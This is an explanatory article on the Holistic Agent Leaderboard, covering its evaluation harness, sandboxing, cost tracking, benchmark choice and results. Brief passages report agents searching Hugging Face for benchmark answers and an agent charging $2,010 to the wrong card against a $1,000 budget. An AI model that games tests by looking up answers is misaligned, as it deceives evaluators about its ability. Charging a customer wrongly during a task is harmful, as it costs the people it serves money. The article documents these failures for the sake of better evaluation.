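# The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: how it evaluates AI agents and what it found

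## What the leaderboard is and why it was built

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public system for testing AI agents. It consists of open-source software that runs the tests, a website that ranks agents by accuracy and cost, and an archive of each agent's steps. A Princeton-led team built it and described it in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026).

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. If a traveller asks an airline to move a booking to the cheapest economy flight, a language model on its own can only write a reply. To make the change, it needs access to the reservation system and tools to search for flights and charge a card. It also needs instructions about the airline's rules, and a program that feeds the result of each action back to it and prompts it for the next one. These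 instructions, tools and control program make up the scaffold. The same model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

Testing an agent takes more than one request. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One of HAL's benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, consists of requests like the traveller's, with software playing the customer. The harness is the software that gives the tasks to the agent, runs it, records what it does and scores the result. A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a run is one pass of one model and scaffold through a whole benchmark. Each rollout produces a log, or transcript, of every model call, tool call and output. The traveller's request is scored as a pass or a fail, but the log also shows which card the agent charged.

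### Authors, dates and scale

The paper appeared online on 13 October 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2026. Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl of Princeton contributed equally as first authors, and Arvind Narayanan, also of Princeton, is the last author. Ten of the 31 authors gave Princeton as their affiliation; the others came from universities including Ohio State, Stanford and Berkeley, and from Microsoft Research and Amazon. The leaderboard is older than the paper. The team's posts, collected on Princeton University's *Insights* page, include results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from 8 August 2025. In September Kapoor wrote there that the field was in "the Windows 95 era of agent evaluation" and that the team had spent a year evaluating agents.

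Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site calls the project a third-party leaderboard. That is a fair description of its relationship to the companies whose models it ranks, although OpenAI supplied credits for running OpenAI models. It is less accurate for the benchmarks, since Kapoor, Stroebl, Narayanan and two other HAL authors created CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and four more helped create the web benchmark Online Mind2Web.

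Kapoor and colleagues claim three contributions. The first is a shared harness that spreads tasks over hundreds of virtual machines and cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. The second is a comparison across models, scaffolds and benchmarks simultaneously. The third is an analysis of the logs, in which a language model searches the transcripts for behaviour that scores do not reveal. For the paper, they ran 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000. The logs contain more than 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each rollout averaged roughly 115,000 tokens and cost a little under two dollars. By November 2026, the total on the site had reached 26,597 rollouts, and the team had paused adding new models.

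### Why an agent is harder to test than a model

A language model answers a prompt with text, which an evaluator can compare with a reference answer. An agent acts on its surroundings, and each action changes what it can do next. If the airline agent cancels the old flight before checking that the new one has a free seat, nothing it writes afterwards will restore the old booking. Agents can also repeat a failed action until they run out of steps. To test an agent, the evaluator has to supply a separate working environment for each task, such as a web browser or a code repository.

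A ranking by accuracy alone also rewards spending, because a developer can often raise an agent's accuracy by letting it call the model many more times. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an earlier paper from the same Princeton group, gave this as a reason to control for cost in every agent evaluation. It added that the underlying models are stochastic, so the same agent can take a different path through the same task on a second attempt.

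### Eight challenges

Kapoor and colleagues identify eight challenges in evaluating agents, the first three of which concern infrastructure. Evaluators ran tasks one after another, so a single benchmark could take weeks. Every benchmark had its own data format, software requirements and scoring code, and setting one up could take a person-week. Evaluators had to repeat all this for each new model, so many leaderboards fell behind the models people were using. The infrastructure was also prone to errors. For example, if a model provider rejects a request because too many arrived at once, and the scaffold neither retries nor reports the problem, the evaluation records a wrong answer that has nothing to do with the agent's ability.

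Another three problems involved missing comparisons. Evaluators seldom reported what an agent cost to run, so buyers could not answer a question posed in Princeton University's *About HAL*: what does it mean if an agent is 1% more accurate but ten times as expensive? Evaluators also lacked a common way to test many models across different domains, so readers could not easily compare a model's results on web tasks with its results in coding. And they rarely compared scaffolds. If one company reports 40% for its model in its own scaffold, and a rival reports 50% for another model in another scaffold, readers cannot tell from the published figures whether the ten-point difference comes from the model, the scaffold or both.

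The remaining two challenges are shortcuts and harmful actions, which evaluations rarely detected or penalised. An agent can earn a point without doing the task, and some of HAL's agents searched for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a public repository of datasets and models. An agent can also do damage while failing, yet web benchmarks give the same score of zero to one that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details. In HAL's airline tests, an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. The team later discarded all accuracy results from the scaffold this agent used because of a separate fault, but the example still shows harm that a pass-or-fail score would not record.

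Evaluators outside Princeton had come to a similar view of scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had thousands of its own transcripts to read. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warned that average pass rates "can flatten important nuances" when used in isolation.

### Predecessors

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, went through a similar standardisation about a decade earlier. The Arcade Learning Environment (2013) gave hundreds of Atari 2600 games a common interface. OpenAI Gym (2016) separated the agent's code from the environment's so that any agent could try any task. HAL's harness does the same for agents that run on language models. Shared environments alone did not make results trustworthy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and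 colleagues documented how much reported gains depended on random variation and tuning, and called for repeated runs and statistical tests. Henderson also co-wrote the HAL paper, but most of its results come from single runs because agents are expensive to run.

Among language model evaluations, HAL's closest predecessor is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which used standardised prompts and scored models on calibration, robustness, fairness, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. Henderson and three Stanford researchers, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and Yifan Mai, worked on both HELM and HAL.

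HAL's agenda comes mostly from the Princeton group's own work in 2024. In April, Kapoor and Narayanan published "AI leaderboards are no longer useful. It's time to switch to Pareto curves" in the *AI evaluation* series of their newsletter. A Pareto curve shows the best accuracy available at each level of cost. *AI Agents That Matter* followed in July. It introduced three simple baseline agents, proposed that developers optimise accuracy and cost together, and reported pervasive problems in reproducing results on two well-known benchmarks, WebArena for web tasks and HumanEval for programming. It also warned that agent benchmarks leave room for shortcuts. Most of the eight challenges already appear in this 2024 work. HAL added the software to act on them, the scale, and the systematic reading of logs.

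### Was the infrastructure missing?

The paper's subtitle calls HAL "the missing infrastructure for AI agent evaluation". To support this claim, Kapoor and colleagues compare HAL with six other systems. AgentBench and AgentGym are collections of interactive tasks for agents, and AgentBoard adds measures of partial progress. BrowserGym brings several web benchmarks under one interface. The Galileo leaderboard ranks the use of tools in business scenarios. *Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues made the ratings below, in which "limited" means partial support.

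| System | Several domains | Models, scaffolds and benchmarks analysed together | Log analysis | Cost comparison | Parallel running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AgentBoard | Yes | No | Limited | No | No |
| AgentGym | Yes | No | No | No | Limited |
| BrowserGym | No | No | Limited | Limited | Yes |
| Galileo | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Inspect | Yes | No | Limited | No | Limited |
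| HAL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

HAL's team chose the table's columns, so it is no surprise that HAL has a "yes" in every one. Some of the other entries are leaderboards, which publish results, and others are tools that anyone can use to produce results, so a "no" means something different for each kind. Inspect is the entry most worth checking, because other organisations had already built on it. Apollo Research, which evaluates the safety of advanced models, had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework before switching to Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated effort as one reason for the switch.

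The "no" for Inspect on cost was narrowly right in October 2025, because Inspect recorded token usage but its users had to add the cost comparison. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks released that month, ran on Inspect and came with its own leaderboard toolkit. The toolkit converted Inspect's token counts to dollars using a frozen price list, so that later price cuts would not distort comparisons with older results. Inspect's current documentation also describes limits on what an agent may spend.

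The "limited" rating for log analysis looks harsher. The UK AI Security Institute published its post on transcript analysis on 10 October 2025, three days before the HAL paper. Its case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covered 6,390 transcripts, compared with the 2,184 in the HAL team's own log analysis. The institute has since worked with the developer Meridian Labs on a dedicated tool. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, the tool can search thousands of transcripts in parallel and check its findings against human labels. It also reads logs from Weave, the monitoring software that HAL's harness uses.

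By November 2026 the rating for parallel running was also out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect describes parallel sets of evaluations, isolated environments on Docker, Kubernetes and other systems, and more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Inspect can also run outside agents such as Claude Code. There are newer shared harnesses too. *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* describes how the software company Quesma moved its benchmark from a mixture of Go, Rust, Python and shell scripts to Harbor, a framework from the Laude Institute, which created the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench.

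The case for the word "missing" is much stronger in the entry for joint analysis of models, scaffolds and benchmarks. Inspect lets evaluators make such a comparison, but someone still has to choose the combinations, pay for the runs and publish the results. The evidence is a survey in which Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier published results on twelve model configurations. These were their nine models, with three of them at two levels of reasoning effort (the setting that controls how much a model may think before it answers). For two of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ScienceAgentBench, HAL is the official leaderboard, and the survey lists no earlier results. The other seven give 84 pairs of benchmark and configuration. Earlier evaluators had tested 34 of these pairs with some scaffold and another 10 without any tools. They had never tested the remaining 40, which include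 every pair on the web benchmark AssistantBench.

Even the 34 are hard to compare with one another. Only two of the benchmarks had results for the same scaffold with four or more of the listed models. The paper reports this as two of nine benchmarks. Two of seven would be fairer, since HAL has an official role in the other two, but the share is small either way. Recent release dates explain some of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which account for 14 of the 40 untested pairs, came out in August 2025, only two months before the paper. The other 26 pairs involve older models. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, had been available since April, but earlier evaluators had tested it at low reasoning effort on only one of the seven benchmarks.

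## How the harness runs an evaluation

A user starts HAL's harness with one command, `hal-eval`, specifying the benchmark, the agent and where to run it. The harness prepares the tasks, runs the agent on each one, scores the answers and writes the results in a format the leaderboard can read directly. These steps are the same for all nine benchmarks.

### From command to score

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by combining web search with reasoning. Each question comes with any accompanying files and a scoring rule. The harness creates a fresh environment for each question, usually a container or a virtual machine, and copies in the question, the files and the agent's code. It keeps the correct answer outside that environment.

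The harness then calls the agent through a Python function named `run`, which is all the agent's developer has to supply. The function takes the task data as input and returns a Python dictionary that pairs the task's identifier with the agent's answer. If the agent answered "Lisbon" to question 17, the function might return `{"question_17": "Lisbon"}`. Before returning an answer, the agent can call a model forty times, open a browser, or write and run its own programs, because the harness needs only the dictionary.

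While the agent works, logging software records every model call. Some benchmarks set a time limit, and the harness stops any agent that exceeds it. If the agent finishes, the harness copies back its answer, files and logs, scores the answer, and deletes the container or virtual machine. Prompt deletion saves money because cloud companies charge for idle machines. After all the tasks have finished, the harness calculates overall accuracy and total token usage and uploads the results.

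The logs go to a public Hugging Face repository in encrypted form. According to Princeton University's *HAL* site, this keeps automated scrapers from collecting the benchmark material in the logs, which might otherwise end up in the training data of later models. The site also provides the decryption script, so a person or a capable agent can still read the logs by following the instructions.

The harness scores agents automatically using each benchmark's own rules, so it also reproduces any mistakes in those rules. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard with automatic grading and 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand.

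### Recording calls and switching models

Model providers report usage in different formats and count tokens differently. To get consistent records, HAL uses Weave, an open-source monitoring tool that connects to the common libraries for calling models. Weave records each model call and tool call, along with its settings and token count, without requiring developers to change the agent's logic.

The harness starts Weave at the beginning of a run, gives the run a unique identifier, and attaches the task's identifier to each call. When two hundred agents work at once, their calls are mixed together in the log, and the identifiers make it possible to sort them into a separate transcript for each agent. HAL later uses the same records to calculate dollar costs and search for unusual behaviour.

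Many scaffolds contain code for only one company's models, and companies may use different names for the same setting. The HAL team added LiteLLM to the scaffolds so that an evaluator could run the same agent with models from several companies. This library accepts requests in one standard format and translates them for each provider.

HAL's agents reach every model through a common route, which is not always the best one for each model. They used OpenAI's older "completions" interface, although the newer "responses" interface can handle structured output better on some tasks. Kapoor and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to change it. Until then, HAL's scores may slightly understate what OpenAI's models can do.

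### Three places to run an agent

The harness can run the same agent code in three places. A developer who is still fixing an agent can run it directly on their own computer. This is quick, but the agent is not isolated, so a mistake could delete the developer's own files. For moderate numbers of tasks, the harness can use Docker containers, which have their own files and installed software but share the core of the host computer's operating system. For large evaluations, it rents virtual machines from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Each behaves as a complete computer with its own operating system, and some have graphics processors for tasks that need them.

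Containers or virtual machines isolate the agents, so one cannot disturb another's task by installing an incompatible library or filling the disk. Isolation also keeps the answers off the agent's machine. It does not block internet access, however, so some HAL agents could look for benchmark answers on Hugging Face.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, has a stricter default. According to its *Sandboxing* documentation, the Docker configuration that Inspect generates blocks all network access from inside the container. A custom configuration does not block access unless the user adds that setting. HAL could not block network access for every benchmark, because three of its nine benchmarks test agents on the web.

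HAL copies the whole agent into the container or virtual machine, whereas Inspect normally runs the agent's code in the main evaluation program, and only the work the agent requests, such as a shell command, runs in the container. HAL's design makes it easier to accept agents from any framework. With Inspect's design, model calls pass through Inspect itself, so it can manage retries and connection limits in the same way for every agent.

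### Why parallel running turns weeks into hours

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, an evaluator wants to test 12 models, and each rollout takes half an hour. Run one after another, the 600 rollouts would take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. Split across 100 virtual machines, with six rollouts on each, they would take about three hours. The models would cost the same either way, because the agents make the same calls.

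The harness limits how many tasks run at once with a semaphore, which works like a fixed set of permits. Each task takes a permit when it starts and returns it when it ends. If all 100 permits are in use, the next task waits until one is returned. Without this limit, the harness could try to start more machines than the evaluator has capacity or money for.

Adding machines speeds up an evaluation only until it reaches the model provider's rate limits, which restrict how many requests or tokens a customer may use in a minute. To continue the invented example, suppose each agent uses 50,000 tokens a minute and the provider allows a million. Only 20 agents can then work at full speed, so the 600 rollouts take 15 hours instead of three.

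HAL's team quickly ran into rate limits at every provider, and spending limits were also an obstacle. Anthropic capped spending at $5,000 a month by default, even for customers in its highest tier, and required special approval to exceed that. Princeton's site lists a cost of $1,351 for one run of Claude Opus 4.1 with the SWE-Agent scaffold on the 50 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, so four such runs would exceed the cap.

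Running tasks in parallel also distorts measurements of speed. An agent may look slow because its machine took a long time to start, or because a hundred other agents were calling the same model. Kapoor and colleagues collected timing data but do not consider it reliable enough to compare agents. Running tasks one at a time would give better figures but would again take weeks, so they plan to time small samples instead. Inspect now handles part of the problem with a "working limit" on each task, which UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains does not count time spent waiting for a connection or retrying a rejected request.

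### Keeping agent code apart from benchmark code

Before HAL, a developer who wanted to test one agent on several benchmarks had to adapt it to each benchmark's software. Ten agents and nine benchmarks could require up to 90 adaptations. With HAL's common interface, developers adapt each agent and each benchmark only once, for a total of 19 adaptations. Kapoor and colleagues report that this cut the work of setting up a benchmark to hours.

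The separation also prevents software conflicts. Benchmark developers often freeze old versions of libraries so that results from different years remain comparable, but an agent may need the latest version of the same library to call a new model. HAL installs the benchmark's and the agent's software in separate environments, so each can use the versions it needs.

The HAL team added LiteLLM to agent scaffolds and altered some of them to prevent failures. The paper's description of "light-weight modifications" is therefore more accurate than Princeton University's claim that the harness works without any changes to an agent's code. A scaffold on the leaderboard may be an adapted copy of the one its developers published, so the model may not be the reason for a gap between HAL's score and theirs.

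The harness's programming interface keeps benchmark code separate from the agent's scaffold, but a benchmark's instructions can still influence the agent's strategy. The tasks in AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web searches, tell the agent not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such strategic advice belongs in the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed it so strictly that it gave no answer even after finding the right information. Its score on those questions therefore reflects the benchmark's wording as well as the model's ability to search.

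AssistantBench's instructions also conflicted with those of the scaffold that HAL used for it. The benchmark requires an empty answer when an agent cannot find the information, while the scaffold requires some text and a separate field marking the attempt as unsuccessful. Agents sometimes used the text to explain why they had not answered. The scoring code treated the explanation as an answer, which lowered the precision of agents that had correctly declined to answer.

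The separation can also fail through shared files. The official software for TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes a scaffold that shows the model worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. Isolation didn't prevent this leak because the harness copied the examples into the environment as part of the agent.

### Failures that HAL's team could repair

Kapoor and colleagues list twelve practical hurdles they met while running the evaluations. Several concern money and effort, but others can change a score even when the evaluation appears to have run correctly.

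Rate-limit errors are the clearest case, because if a scaffold neither retries nor reports them, the interrupted tasks count as wrong answers. Suppose an agent would solve 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%. If rate limits interrupt five tasks, three of which it would have solved, its score falls to 54%. The same agent might have scored 60% if the evaluator had run fewer tasks at once.

HAL's team modified scaffolds to prevent silent failures, and the harness records exceptions, the error messages a program produces when something goes wrong. If a new scaffold that the team hasn't examined hides its errors, the harness still receives a normal-looking dictionary with a poor answer in it.

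Inspect treats errors that reach it as a separate category. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, an error in one task stops the whole evaluation by default, and the evaluator can restart it without repeating finished tasks. To continue despite errors, the evaluator can set a tolerance, such as errors in 10% of tasks. Inspect then leaves the tasks with errors unscored and displays a warning. In the example above, the agent would get 27 out of 45, which is again 60%.

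Leaving tasks out can bias the results, though. Long tasks involve more model calls, so they are more likely to hit a rate limit. If they are also harder, leaving them out makes the agent look better than it is. Retrying introduces a different bias. UK AISI gives the example of an agent bug that only certain inputs trigger, which gives the affected tasks extra attempts and so more chances to succeed. It advises evaluators to check whether the results of retried tasks differ noticeably from the rest.

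Avoiding errors is better than handling them afterward. HAL's semaphore limits the number of tasks running at once, but tasks vary in how many model calls they make. Inspect limits the calls themselves. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* describes a newer default in which Inspect starts with 20 simultaneous requests to a model and increases the number, up to 100, while the provider keeps up. When the provider reports a rate limit, Inspect cuts the number by a fifth. After a server failure, it holds the number steady, because sending fewer requests would not end an outage. Inspect retries rejected requests indefinitely unless the user sets a limit, with waits that grow from three seconds to 25 minutes by the tenth attempt.

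Changes to a provider's interface cause more visible breakdowns. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting called `stop`, which tells a model to end its output at a chosen piece of text. Many scaffolds relied on it and broke with the new models. The HAL team fixed the scaffolds it used so that it could test these models, but their scores are harder to compare with those of older models, which may come from the scaffolds before the fix.

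LiteLLM had a similar fault. It decided whether a model accepted a reasoning-effort setting by checking whether the model's name matched the pattern of OpenAI's "o" series, such as o3. GPT-5 accepted the setting, but its name didn't match, so evaluators could not use the setting until someone updated the library. An evaluator who left the setting out would have tested GPT-5 at a different reasoning effort from the one they intended. HAL's team fixed many bugs in LiteLLM.

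The longest delay came from a bug in Weave, the logging tool, which took months to resolve even though the HAL team had direct access to the engineers who maintain it. The team found and helped fix critical bugs in Weave, but it could not work around this one and had to wait. An agent may still return the right answer when logging fails, but the fault can leave evaluators without trustworthy costs or complete transcripts, which HAL exists largely to provide.

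### Failures that the team could only document

Other problems arise in the provider's systems, which evaluators cannot inspect or change. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, began serving DeepSeek's updated R1 0528 on the day of its release, under the name it had used for the original R1. An evaluator who ran one scaffold before that day and another after it would have unknowingly compared two different models, and might have credited the second scaffold with any improvement.

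The version can even change during a single task. OpenRouter passes requests on to several hosting companies. With its default settings, one call could go to a copy of the model that stores its numbers in 8-bit form and the next to a 4-bit copy. The 4-bit format uses less memory and computing power, but it is less exact and can change the model's output. The score then reflects an unknown mix of the two, and an evaluator may mistake the effect of that mix for a difference between agents.

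OpenRouter also requires a different format for the reasoning-effort setting than OpenAI's own interface does, even for the same model. A library can translate the format, but the settings still aren't equivalent between companies because "high" has no shared definition.

The name of a software environment can also refer to different contents over time. Inspect's default Docker image, `python:3.12-bookworm`, is a label that its publisher can move to a newer version. UK AISI recommends that evaluators who want to control when updates arrive specify the image's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents. Evaluators who use a hosted model have no such fingerprint for its weights.

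Small library updates can subtly alter an agent's behaviour, so evaluators have reason to keep old versions where they can. But new models often require new versions, so the team had to choose between updating everything and patching old libraries by hand. Updating makes earlier scores harder to reproduce, while patching adds maintenance work. Separate environments limit these problems, but the team still has to choose.

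High cost is another constraint that software cannot fix, and it limits HAL mostly to single runs. Without repeats, HAL's team cannot say how much a score would vary between runs, and some of the hidden changes described above would add to that variation.

### What changed in 2026

Inspect's developers have since made it easier to find out which model answered a request. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 6 October Inspect began to log the IDs that providers assign to requests, including retried requests. From the same date, it prices each request according to the model that served it, including requests sent through OpenRouter or a LiteLLM server. On 14 October it began to keep the headers of each response, which are technical details that accompany the model's text. These records can reveal a model substitution if the provider reports it, but they would not reveal that a model's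 weights had changed while its name stayed the same.

Silent errors are also still turning up. Inspect can run an outside agent in a container and pass its model calls through a bridge. Until a fix on 9 October, an error partway through a model's reply could reach the agent as a garbled success message, leaving it no clear signal to retry. HAL's team had encountered much the same fault in its scaffolds a year earlier.

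Evaluators also have less need to build their own system for running many machines, as the HAL team did for Azure. Inspect can now divide one task set among several worker processes, according to UK AISI's documentation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* connects Inspect to the cloud services Daytona and Modal, so evaluators can run more tasks at once than a single computer could.

### Installing the harness

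HAL's harness supports benchmarks beyond the nine in the paper. For example, *hal-harness*, SourcePulse's summary of the code repository, lists AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps.

The harness is meant to run an evaluation with a single command, but the evaluator first has to install the software and enter access keys for the model providers, Weave and Hugging Face. Several benchmarks also require the evaluator to download files manually, install extra software or decrypt protected files. SWE-bench Verified Mini does not run on computers with ARM processors, such as recent Macs, so users of those computers have to rent a virtual machine even to test one task.

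## Which tasks, models and scaffolds were tested

The main analysis in the HAL paper covers nine benchmarks, nine models and nine scaffolds, but not every combination of them. The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions the scores can support.

### Nine benchmarks from a list of thirty

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 30 benchmarks in five fields where companies were building agents: web navigation, software engineering, scientific research, customer service and cybersecurity. They looked for high construct validity, meaning that success on a task reflects the ability its developers set out to measure. They picked three of the nine web benchmarks, three of the five research benchmarks, two of the 13 coding benchmarks, and TAU-bench, the only customer-service benchmark on the list.

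The list also included two cybersecurity benchmarks, CyBench and CVE-Bench. The team left cybersecurity for future work because such a benchmark was difficult to integrate with the harness, even though HAL authors had helped create both. None of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks tests hacking, which is a gap because its intended users include safety researchers.

The paper does not rate the 30 candidates, so readers cannot check why Online Mind2Web, for example, made the list and WebArena did not. It cites a 2025 guide to agent benchmarks that Kapoor co-wrote, both for its standard of validity and for known problems with TAU-bench's task descriptions and scoring. HAL authors also worked on three of the chosen benchmarks: CORE-Bench, Online Mind2Web and ScienceAgentBench (four HAL authors).

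| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What counts as success | Tasks used | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Find information that would take a person several minutes of browsing | Correct answer, with partial credit | 33 | Browser-Use |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Rerun a published paper's code and answer questions about the results | Correct answers in the required format | 45 | CORE-Agent, generalist |
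| GAIA | Answer questions using web search, files and reasoning | Exact match with the reference answer | 165 | Open Deep Research |
| Online Mind2Web | Complete a task on a live website, such as filtering a shop's products | Pass or fail for the whole task | 300 | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
| SciCode | Write code for a scientific research problem | Code passes the problem's tests | 65 | SciCode Tool Calling |
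| ScienceAgentBench | Analyse or plot data from published research | Pass or fail for the whole task | 102 | SAB Self-Debug |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project | Fix passes the project's tests | 50 | SWE-Agent, generalist |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle a simulated customer's request under an airline's rules | Actions match the answer key | 50 | Generalist |
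| USACO | Solve a problem from a programming competition | Program passes the test cases | 307 | USACO Episodic + Semantic |

The team took the task-specific scaffolds from earlier work. It built the generalist scaffold itself and gave it tools including web search, a browser, a file editor, a command line and a Python interpreter. TAU-bench Airline has only the generalist scaffold because the team discarded the task-specific one that contained leaked test examples.

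### Two contrasting tasks

In one TAU-bench Airline task, which takes only a few actions, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The airline's rules forbid this, so the agent has to refuse and offer instead to cancel the reservation and book a new one. The customer, played by a language model, tells the agent to just cancel. The agent then calls the cancellation tool, which changes the reservation's status in the airline's database to "cancelled".

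In a CORE-Bench Hard task, the agent receives the code behind a published paper and questions about the results, such as what label appears on a figure's axis. It has to work out which libraries the code needs, install them, run the code, and find the answers in the output and figures. It then writes the answers to `report.json`, using the exact field names and data types the task specifies. One outdated component can block the whole attempt. In one of HAL's runs, a conflict over a small library called configparser prevented the agent from installing the machine-learning software the paper's code required.

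### The models

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models, a mix of leading models from mid-2025 and cheaper ones. Newer models have since superseded all of them. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, as of September 2025.

| Model | Developer | Input price | Output price | Reasoning effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 15.00 | 75.00 | None, high |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.00 | 15.00 | None, high |
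| o3 | OpenAI | 2.00 | 8.00 | Medium |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 2.00 | 8.00 | Not a reasoning model |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.25 | 10.00 | Medium |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1.10 | 4.40 | Low, high |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 3.00 | 7.00 | Default |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 1.25 | 1.25 | Not a reasoning model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 0.10 | 0.40 | Not a reasoning model |

Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for input and almost 190 times as much for output. The team wanted this price range so it could compare accuracy with cost. The reasoning variants bring the total to 12 configurations. For Anthropic's models, the "high" setting meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. OpenAI does not publish the token budgets for its reasoning settings.

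### Gaps in the grid

The benchmark table lists 12 benchmark-scaffold pairs. Running all 12 model configurations on each pair would give 144 combinations, but the paper analyses 142. The missing two are DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 with SeeAct, probably because SeeAct works from screenshots and these models accept only text.

HAL did not run every model on every benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Opus 4.1, which the team estimated would cost about $20,000 to run. That estimate looks reasonable, since the four Sonnet 4 runs cost about $3,760 together and Opus 4.1 tokens cost five times as much, which would put the bill near $19,000. That is almost half of what HAL spent on everything else. Opus 4.1 therefore has no score on HAL's largest web benchmark.

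The label "DeepSeek R1" also covers two releases. The AssistantBench and SciCode results come from the May 2025 version, while most of the others come from the January version, so comparing R1's scores across benchmarks partly means comparing two different models.

Kapoor and colleagues completed 186 runs but excluded 44 from the main analysis because they had not tried those set-ups on every model. The excluded runs include the generalist scaffold on GAIA and models outside the main nine, such as Claude Opus 4 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. These runs still appear in the paper's leaderboards for individual benchmarks, so the top score on a leaderboard can belong to an agent that is not in the main comparison.

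Two large benchmarks supply almost half of the 21,730 rollouts. Online Mind2Web accounts for 6,600, from 22 runs of 300 tasks, and USACO adds nearly 4,000 from 13 runs. TAU-bench Airline, the only customer service benchmark, supplies 700.

The scores are best for comparing models on the same benchmark with the same scaffold. Six of the nine benchmarks have only one scaffold in the main analysis, so a low score on those could be due to hard tasks or a weak scaffold.

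### Why one overall ranking would mislead

If agents had a single general ability, the same models would lead on every benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. They took each model's best score from any scaffold and compared eight benchmarks in pairs, leaving out TAU-bench Airline.

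The mean correlation across the 28 pairs of benchmarks was 0.46, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on another, but with many exceptions. CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini, which both require work in code repositories, had a correlation of 0.77. AssistantBench and CORE-Bench Hard had a correlation of only 0.067. Claude Opus 4.1 without extra reasoning came first among the main configurations on CORE-Bench Hard but tenth of 12 on AssistantBench.

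The paper says the benchmarks cluster by type of task, with average correlations of 0.58 among the scientific benchmarks and 0.58 among the web benchmarks, though the web figures in its table average slightly less, at 0.56. The two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO, fit this pattern poorly, with a correlation of only 0.093. For example, o4-mini at low reasoning effort tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified Mini but came ninth of 12 on USACO. Across all the pairs in the table, the average correlation is 0.50 within a field and 0.45 between fields, so sharing a field is weak evidence that two benchmarks will rank models alike.

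These correlations are rough estimates. With a dozen configurations, a correlation below about 0.6 could plausibly be due to chance, and most of the 28 are below that. Random variation in the scores also pushes correlations towards zero, so some of the disagreement between benchmarks may be noise.

Even so, a single benchmark can change which model has the higher overall average. o3 and Opus 4.1 without extra reasoning both attempted eight of the benchmarks, and their best scores on these in the main analysis average 31.3% for o3 and 34.8% for Opus 4.1. Without TAU-bench Airline, which has 50 tasks, o3 leads by 32.9% to 32.0%. HAL's site avoids this problem by ranking agents separately on each benchmark.

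Even within a benchmark, the leader can change with the difficulty of the questions. Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* page shows Claude Opus 4 narrowly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall, both with high reasoning effort. But on the 26 questions at the hardest of GAIA's three levels, Sonnet answered 15 correctly and Opus 11.

### The best agent and any agent

For seven benchmarks, the paper also reports the share of tasks that at least one agent solved. It uses this "any agent" figure as a sign of how close a benchmark is to saturation, the point at which agents solve nearly every task and their scores no longer distinguish them.

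| Benchmark | Evaluations reported | Best agent | Any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 23 | 64.8% | 96.4% |
| Online Mind2Web | 22 | 42.3% | 88.3% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 14 | 56.0% | 86.0% |
| USACO | 13 | 69.7% | 78.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 27 | 54.0% | 78.0% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 33 | 51.1% | 77.8% |
| SciCode | 21 | 9.2% | 16.9% |

The highest score on GAIA, 64.8% (107 of 165 questions), came from Claude Opus 4 in the generalist scaffold, a run outside the main analysis. Across all agents, 159 of the questions were solved by at least one agent.

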